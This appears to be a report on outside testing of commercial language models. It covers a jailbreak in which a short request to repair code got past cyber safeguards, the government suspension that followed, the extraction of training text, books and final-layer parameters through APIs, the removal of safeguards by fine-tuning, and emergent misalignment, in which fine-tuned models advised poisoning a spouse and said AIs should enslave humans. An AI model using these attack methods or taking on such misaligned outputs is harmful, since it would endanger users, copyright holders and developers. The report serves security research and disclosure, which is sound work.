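Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, describes the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had privately sent her the researchers' paper and asked for her opinion. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and added new code containing vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the repair request was only three words long.

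Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions could fit the same code, because one way to test a repair is to check whether the attack still works.

The report reached the US government. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it.

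The government's reasoning is harder to reconstruct than Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national-security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives more grounds for the order. It reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had heard of only one potential jailbreak. If several companies had found their own, officials had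 more reason to worry than the Amazon report alone would give them.

There is a reasonable argument for acting first. Officials had learned that a very simple request got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability, and they couldn't know what else it would unlock. Unlike a suspension, an attack couldn't be reversed. This argument is strongest for a pause of a few days while someone checks the evidence, and weaker for an order so broad that even Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access to the models they were supposed to fix.

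Some people suspected other motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and its willingness to weaken other export controls, raised serious questions about whether the concern was objective.

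### What the review found, and the return of Fable 5

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also checked whether weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models Anthropic tried, at least eight including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

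This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the technique can do, because the flaws in their code were already known or deliberately planted, and Anthropic described the ones it saw as relatively simple. Nobody has published results from the same request on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

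Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. That describes most of what the researchers did. In its list of uses, Anthropic classes repairing simple vulnerabilities as harmless and finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk. But it classes developing exploits as high-risk, which the classifiers should block. The one exploit demonstration arguably belonged in that category, even if a weaker model could have written the exploit.

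Dozens of outside security experts signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the order. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that coding models fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. In the fullest argument against the order, Moussouris wrote that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and that any attempt to remove that ability would weaken the model for defence. She added that attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models, which American export controls can't reach.

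Moussouris had seen something similar before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She was in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. Her views deserve weight, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reader, and she says the colleagues who supported the letter had not read the paper.

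Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Some information may very occasionally still get through, but not in enough detail to help an attacker, according to the company. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore right that blocking the technique would hinder defenders, though wrong if she meant that nobody could block it. After the model returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Anthropic has not quantified the extra false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether the change was worth it.

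CAISI, part of the same Commerce Department that had issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", including the old ones that Amazon had got round. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and the company had an incentive to quote the most favourable part.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July (also reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers had been without the model for nearly three weeks, although press accounts such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* give the figure as two.

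### Grading a jailbreak

During the dispute, officials and Anthropic had no shared way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Testers also face this problem in their routine work. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that laboratories listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity and set their own timetable for fixes.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria for severity, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Amazon report makes a useful test of them:

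| Criterion | What makes a jailbreak worse | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | No gain shown, since weaker models reproduced the results |
| Breadth | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Limited: several vulnerabilities, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill turns it into an attack | Mixed: a trivial request, then several manual steps |
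| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or guess the technique | High: an everyday request, and in the press within days |

The ratings in the last column are approximate because Amazon's paper is not public. In a fuller draft, Anthropic turned the criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Assessors add up the scores for the four criteria to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

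So the Amazon report scores CJS-0, even though it would earn points on the other criteria. This may help explain why the two sides saw it so differently. An official who hears that three ordinary words got past the safeguards learns about ease and discoverability, while Anthropic was looking at capability gain. The score would change if someone showed that the technique could find flaws that other models miss. Anthropic also drafted the rule after the event, and the resulting score supports its own position. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring.

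Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

This makes sense for measuring the extra harm from one model, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can make jailbreaks of other companies' models look less severe. This happens if assessors count help as already available when an attacker could get it from a weakly protected model, such as either of the two whose safeguards broke for under $300 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

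The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, has since taken up the idea. On 10 November 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. The system is still a proposal, and a government that receives an alarming report is free to ignore the rating.

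### What the case proves about testing before release

Amazon's report doesn't contradict Anthropic's testers, who had reported no universal jailbreak, because Amazon did not find one either. A better test of their work is whether anyone has found one since. Anthropic knew of none by 30 June, and FAR.AI's attacks in July produced none below its $14,000 estimate. This is some evidence that the testing before launch answered the most important question correctly, though Pliny's claim is unresolved and the British institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

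It is less clear whether the testers missed Amazon's technique. They may never have asked the model to repair vulnerable code, or they may have seen it do so and counted that as correct behaviour, because Anthropic wanted to allow such repairs. In the second case, more hours of testing would not have helped. Anthropic would have needed to decide beforehand what the model should do when an ordinary repair also reveals how to attack the code.

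The number of hours is also a poor guide to what testers covered. People trying to win a bounty for a universal jailbreak probably spend their time on elaborate attacks, so a thousand hours of testing can miss simple ones like the one Amazon's researchers used, a request any programmer might make.

This isn't a clear success for unaffiliated testing either, because Amazon had financial ties to Anthropic and its researchers compared Fable 5 with Mythos, which ordinary customers couldn't use. But the part that mattered seems to have needed only Fable 5, so a customer with no connection to Anthropic could probably have found the same thing in the first few days.

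Anthropic responded with promises about testing before and after release. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and provide computing power for joint research. For other researchers, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where they can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A new team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

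Early access alone would probably not have prevented the suspension. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still issued the order three days after the launch. A quick comparison with weaker models might have helped more, if officials had been willing to wait for it.

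## Extracting training data and model parameters through an API

People who jailbreak a model usually want its help with something harmful, but others want information stored in the model itself. They have obtained two kinds: passages of training text that the model memorised and can repeat word for word, and facts about the model's parameters, which a customer can calculate from the numbers an API returns.

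*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies extracting training data and extracting parameters as "model extraction", but the two harm different people. Leaked training text can expose a stranger's phone number or a novelist's book, while leaked parameters mainly harm the developer by revealing a trade secret.

### Memorised text in ChatGPT

The best-known leak of training text came from gpt-3.5-turbo, the API version of the model behind ChatGPT. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examined how much text an outsider could extract without having seen any of the training data. Seven of its ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the work came largely from a rival laboratory.

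The researchers began with an ordinary test, giving ChatGPT short random snippets of web text to continue and collecting 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Passages copied from known web pages made up 0.02 per cent of the tokens, the lowest share of any model they studied. The share was 0.85 per cent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related model that doesn't hold conversations.

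Then one of the researchers noticed, while working on something else, that when the model was told to repeat a single word over and over, it often broke off after a few hundred repetitions and produced unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the model's training data. The copying rate was about 150 times higher than in the ordinary test.

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so to tell memorised text from invented text, the researchers combined four large public datasets into nine terabytes of web text, indexed it, and searched it for every passage the model had produced. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. An earlier comparison of recent news articles with older datasets had found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe. They also excluded repetitive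 strings such as lists of numbers.

A match doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on that particular page, but it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The method is much more likely to miss memorised text than to overcount it. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150, whereas the index had caught only 70.

The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data for $200 in API fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. Others came from novels, poems, research papers and computer code. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found memorised examples in about 17 per cent.

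The researchers estimate that a determined attacker with more money could have extracted around a gigabyte of training data. That figure is much less certain than the 10,000 passages, because it assumes that ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as that of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. A standard statistical method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, which they think is far too low.

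### Why ordinary tests had found so little

The usual test for memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a document and check whether it produces the rest. A chat model can fail this test on a passage it has memorised, because it tends to reply to the text instead of continuing it, and its developer may also have trained it not to recite.

Nasr and colleagues could measure how much this mattered because they now had passages they knew the model had memorised. They took the 1,000 longest and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It supplied the missing ending exactly in 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the non-chat version. So the memorised text had survived the training that turned the model into a chatbot, but the standard test now rarely extracted it.

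OpenAI hasn't published how it tested gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers suspect it looked for privacy problems, since its report on GPT-4 describes such tests. If so, its testers failed to bring out the behaviour. Testing the base model would probably have worked better, but only OpenAI could do that because it had not released the model.

Heavy public use didn't expose the leak either. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' blog post, notes that the chatbot had 100 million weekly users, yet as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported it leaking training data at such a rate. Several people noticed the odd response to repeated words in August 2023 but took it for gibberish or a curiosity. The researchers first saw it on 11 July and didn't understand what it was until 31 July, when they compared the text with a public dataset.

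The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for repairs. In the paper, they thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the problem but do not describe the fix. In the blog post, they warn against confusing an exploit with the vulnerability behind it. A filter that blocks requests to repeat a word would stop this exploit, but the memorised text would stay in the model, where another attack could extract it.

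*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training, one of them by fine-tuning. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

Attackers can do more with open-weight models because they control the whole system. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 18.8 per cent from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3-Instruct without using any of its training data, compared with 2.8 per cent for an attack based on fine-tuning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports recovering post-training examples by using the hidden markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Companies that run closed models insert those markers themselves, so a customer would first have to imitate them. The severity of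 this threat to closed models remains untested.

### Whole books from four commercial models

Some of the longest extracted texts are books. Researchers had already extracted entire novels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, but commercial products have safeguards meant to prevent this. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those safeguards work.

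Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, the researchers tried to extract thirteen books from four models through their APIs. They gave each model a book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a published jailbreak, a program that randomly changes the wording of a request until the model complies. If the first reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

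They then measured how much of the book had come out in the right order and nearly word for word, counting only passages of at least 100 words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
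| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers say the table should not be read as a ranking, because they adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the single most successful run. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more text. The 4.0 per cent, about 3,200 words, is therefore a minimum for what the model had memorised.

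Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, and all four models failed at the first step with one romance novel, *The Duchess War*. The researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised, so the models would probably reproduce less of an average book. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the training data, and as expected, no model could continue it.

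The developers clearly knew that models might recite copyrighted text, because two of the models refused to begin and Google's API sometimes cut off Gemini's answers with a notice about copyrighted material. It is less clear whether they knew how much text could get past these safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues say that developers' release reports usually measure memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens of a document and checking whether it produces the next 50, and that this test is generally ineffective on chat models. A system card could therefore report little memorisation for a model that will recite most of a novel.

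The team notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, but companies routinely retire old models, and the team doesn't attribute the removal to the disclosure. The procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December, when the 90-day disclosure period ended. None of the four models is a frontier model any more, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

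One of the two lead authors, A. Feder Cooper, worked for Microsoft until December 2025. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so for GPT-4.1 the study doesn't strictly meet the requirement of no financial tie. The paper states that its results should not be attributed to Microsoft, and the researchers used only access that customers could buy.

At $120 for a novel, this is an impractical way to pirate books, but the results matter to the courts deciding whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books. In two American cases in 2025, judges found that such training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of substantial copying in the models' outputs. A German court has since ruled against OpenAI, finding that both the memorised text inside a model and the text it outputs can infringe copyright. OpenAI has appealed. Ahmed and colleagues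 leave the legal analysis to others, but acknowledge that a court might treat copying that needs a jailbreak differently from copying that follows a plain request.

### How a model's scores reveal its size

Extracting parameters takes some linear algebra. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each choice it scores all V tokens in its vocabulary, where V is about 100,000 for GPT-4. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector, whose length h is typically a few thousand. The model's final layer is a table of parameters with one row of h weights for each token. To get a token's score, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching weight in that token's row and adds up the results.

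All V scores therefore depend on only h numbers. However many lists of scores a customer collects, at most h can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. The number of independent lists is called the rank.

A toy model with five tokens (V = 5) and a hidden vector of two numbers (h = 2) shows how this works:

| Token | Weights | Prompt 1: hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2: hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3: hidden vector (2, −1) |
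|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Token D's score for prompt 1, for example, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Suppose a customer can see the scores but not the weights or the hidden vectors. The scores for prompts 1 and 2 are not multiples of each other, so they are independent. But in every row, the score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1. Three unrelated lists of five numbers would almost never have such a relationship. The rank is 2, so the customer can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

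With a real model, the customer collects more than h lists and looks for the point where the rank stops growing. The extra lists never fit perfectly because of rounding errors, so the customer calculates the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looks for a sudden drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) checked the method on open models whose sizes they knew. For a Pythia model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

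No commercial API showed customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. By raising different tokens in turn, the researchers could bring each into the top five and read its log-probability. Within one answer, every log-probability is the token's score minus the same constant, so once the researchers subtracted the increase they had added, the differences between log-probabilities gave the differences between the original scores.

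### What the researchers recovered

Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the attack on five OpenAI models in early 2024:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted (estimated cost $12) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not extracted (estimated cost $2,000) |
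| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not extracted (estimated cost $8,000) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers agreed to its request not to publish the two sizes for gpt-3.5-turbo, which was still an important product. They also chose not to extract the newer models' final layers, to keep the weights secure.

Even for ada and babbage, the researchers recovered the final layer only up to a transformation. Doubling every weight in the toy model and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged, and many more complicated changes also cancel out. Which version the developer is using therefore can't be determined from the scores.

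The attack did not recover any of the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's parameters. It relies on the last step being linear (only multiplying and adding), but the earlier layers include non-linear steps. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say that the attack probably can't be extended to a whole model and that they saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The hidden size is a clue to the total number of parameters, but doesn't determine it.

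This work was not strictly unaffiliated, because OpenAI gave permission in advance and employed one of the fourteen authors. The permission also spared the researchers the legal uncertainty that testers usually face. But the attack required only the access an ordinary customer has, as another group showed almost immediately.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), of the University of Southern California, independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and because corrupted data would make the estimate too high. A model of that width would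 typically have about 7 billion active parameters.

One group agreed to withhold the exact numbers it had found, and OpenAI has not confirmed the estimate the other group published. That estimate is plausible, but the argument from powers of two is weaker than it looks, because Carlini and colleagues found that babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

### How OpenAI and Google changed their APIs

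Members of Carlini's group had thought of the basic method in 2020, but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

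The changes made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Without log-probabilities, a customer can still adjust the logit biases and watch which token the model picks, but this costs about ten times as much. Removing logit bias would have been safer, but customers who used it for legitimate purposes would have lost it.

This leak came from combining two API settings that were each harmless alone, so testing the model itself before release would not have revealed it. The companies' response suggests they hadn't recognised the danger, even though researchers had described the limit on a model's scores in 2018.

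Log-probabilities can also leak smaller details without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out how precisely a model stores its scores. To test for a 16-bit format, which allows only 65,536 values, they looked for a single number that could be added to all twenty log-probabilities from one answer to turn each into a value the format allows. Their results indicate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit scores and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format, though they could not confirm this independently. They considered the work safe to publish partly because, according to their blog post *Precision Extraction*, the current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return log-probabilities.

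### Trade secrets and the public interest

The case for publishing is easy to make when a chatbot reveals people's phone numbers, but harder when the research extracts a model's parameters. OpenAI has said that it withholds the size and design of its models for reasons of competition and safety, and nobody's privacy depended on the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo. One could therefore object that this research exposes a developer's trade secret without benefiting the public.

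Finlayson and colleagues reply that the harm is small, since knowing the hidden size doesn't let a competitor copy the final layer or improve its own model. They also say customers could benefit by checking which model they are paying for and whether the company has quietly replaced it. The set of score lists that a model can produce works as a signature for this, because it changes when the developer retrains the final layer. Carlini and colleagues add that the weakness existed whether or not anyone reported it. Two groups found it at about the same time, which makes it more likely that somebody with worse intentions would have found it too.

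Researchers have since shown that log-probabilities are useful for detecting changes to models behind an API. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token from each. In laboratory tests, their method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

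The reply is convincing about the harm to developers, which seems to have been slight. The benefit to the public is less certain, because the research also gave companies a reason to withhold the data that such checks need. Finlayson and colleagues had hoped for the opposite and argued that their findings did not call for changes to APIs. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, suggests as a compromise that companies keep returning log-probabilities at least for open-weight models and those behind the frontier, where theft isn't a threat.

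## What fine-tuning services revealed

OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. The recommended uses are mundane, such as sorting documents or producing answers in a fixed format. But fine-tuning also gave outsiders their only way to change a closed model, rather than just question it or learn about it from log-probabilities. Researchers used it to remove models' safeguards, and Owain Evans's group used it for the experiments with GPT-4o and insecure code.

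### How a customer trains a closed model

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer prepares a file of at least ten examples, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI screens the file and trains a copy of the model on its own computers. The customer can then send requests to the new model through the API, but never receives its parameters.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this total:

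−log p(a₁) − log p(a₂) − … − log p(aₙ)

Here p(a₁) is the probability that the model assigns to the first uploaded answer given its request, and so on for all n examples. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent adds 4.6 to the total, and one with a probability of 50 per cent adds only 0.7. The formula covers only the uploaded examples, so any change that makes those answers more likely reduces the total, whatever it does to the model's replies on other subjects.

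After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has described similar checks on the training data and the finished model. The screening can also reject harmless files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had refused a file as unsafe although its own moderation tool had flagged nothing in it.

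### Training the safeguards away

Two months after the service opened, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Ten examples with no openly harmful content also worked, so filtering out openly harmful text would not have been enough to prevent this. Fine-tuning on popular public datasets meant to make models more helpful also weakened the safeguards somewhat. A company could therefore fine-tune a chatbot for schools and make it less safe without noticing.

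The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. In a policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

Developers have since added more screening, so the 2023 result is mostly of historical interest. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the newer defences worked. Several of the researchers work at FAR.AI, so the study isn't strictly unaffiliated, but they used only services that companies sell to customers. They fine-tuned the strongest models each company offered for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted the Claude model, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

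The researchers got past the screening and trained models from all three developers to comply with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes. They scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless to a criminal) to 1 (as useful as possible). Their strongest method scored 0.8 or more, while several strong jailbreaks without fine-tuning scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Fine-tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. GPT-4.1 was quicker, taking less than an hour in all, including ten minutes of a person's time.

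On a standard test of general knowledge, three of the four OpenAI models did about as well after this training as before. That makes the attack more worrying than many jailbreaks, which tend to make a model's answers worse. But the 0-to-1 score measures how willing, specific and convincing an answer is, not whether the instructions would work. The Claude result also comes from a small model that was already old in 2025.

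Murphy and colleagues conclude that a company releasing a fine-tunable model should assume it is also releasing a version without safeguards. Better screening might make that assumption too pessimistic, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI auditor that examines the training data and queries the model before and after training. It caught 56.2 per cent of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

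### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted to know whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. They weren't trying to remove safeguards. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the training data labelled the code as insecure.

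The new model wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it for ratings out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions, 40. These ratings made them curious, so they asked for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. When they tried innocent questions, its answers included advice to poison a husband the user was tired of and a claim that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

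They also ran the comparisons needed to tell whether the insecure code was responsible:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| GPT-4o | Training to stop refusing harmful requests | Much rarer than after insecure code |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Insecure code | Some, but fewer than GPT-4o |
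| GPT-4o mini | Insecure code | None, unless the question asked for code |

In another version of the experiment, the users in the training file said they needed insecure code for a security class. Those models did not turn hostile, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. It also seems to matter that the answers would harm a user who had asked for ordinary help.

Open-weight models also became misaligned. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*, reported that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers at Imperial College London later trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and the models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

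The percentages depend on the questions used. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was more than three times higher on the selected questions than on the larger set. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such rates also depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold. In their tests on eight open-weight models, two models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. The comparison with GPT-4o without the fine-tuning is more reliable than any single percentage, because both models were asked the same questions.

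### Bad characters, or similar questions

OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's internals, which Betley's group could not. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by reproducing the effect and extending it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question stayed aligned. Slightly wrong advice caused a little more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, so safety training neither caused nor prevented it.

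The team then used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of patterns, and looked for those that had become stronger after the bad training. One of these patterns normally responds to text in which nasty characters speak. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

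Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, and some of them are villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give someone insecure code without a warning. Strengthening the villain persona therefore makes the uploaded answers more likely, which reduces the total in the training formula, but it also makes the model more likely to advocate enslaving humans.

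Other groups have found support for this in open-weight models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in four models to web pages about villains and domination.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think a simpler explanation is enough. They measured how much a question differed from the training examples in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The greater the difference, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect relationship). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the misalignment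 rate by about half even though the content stayed the same. A model that was only prompted to be evil didn't show this pattern, so they reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil persona.

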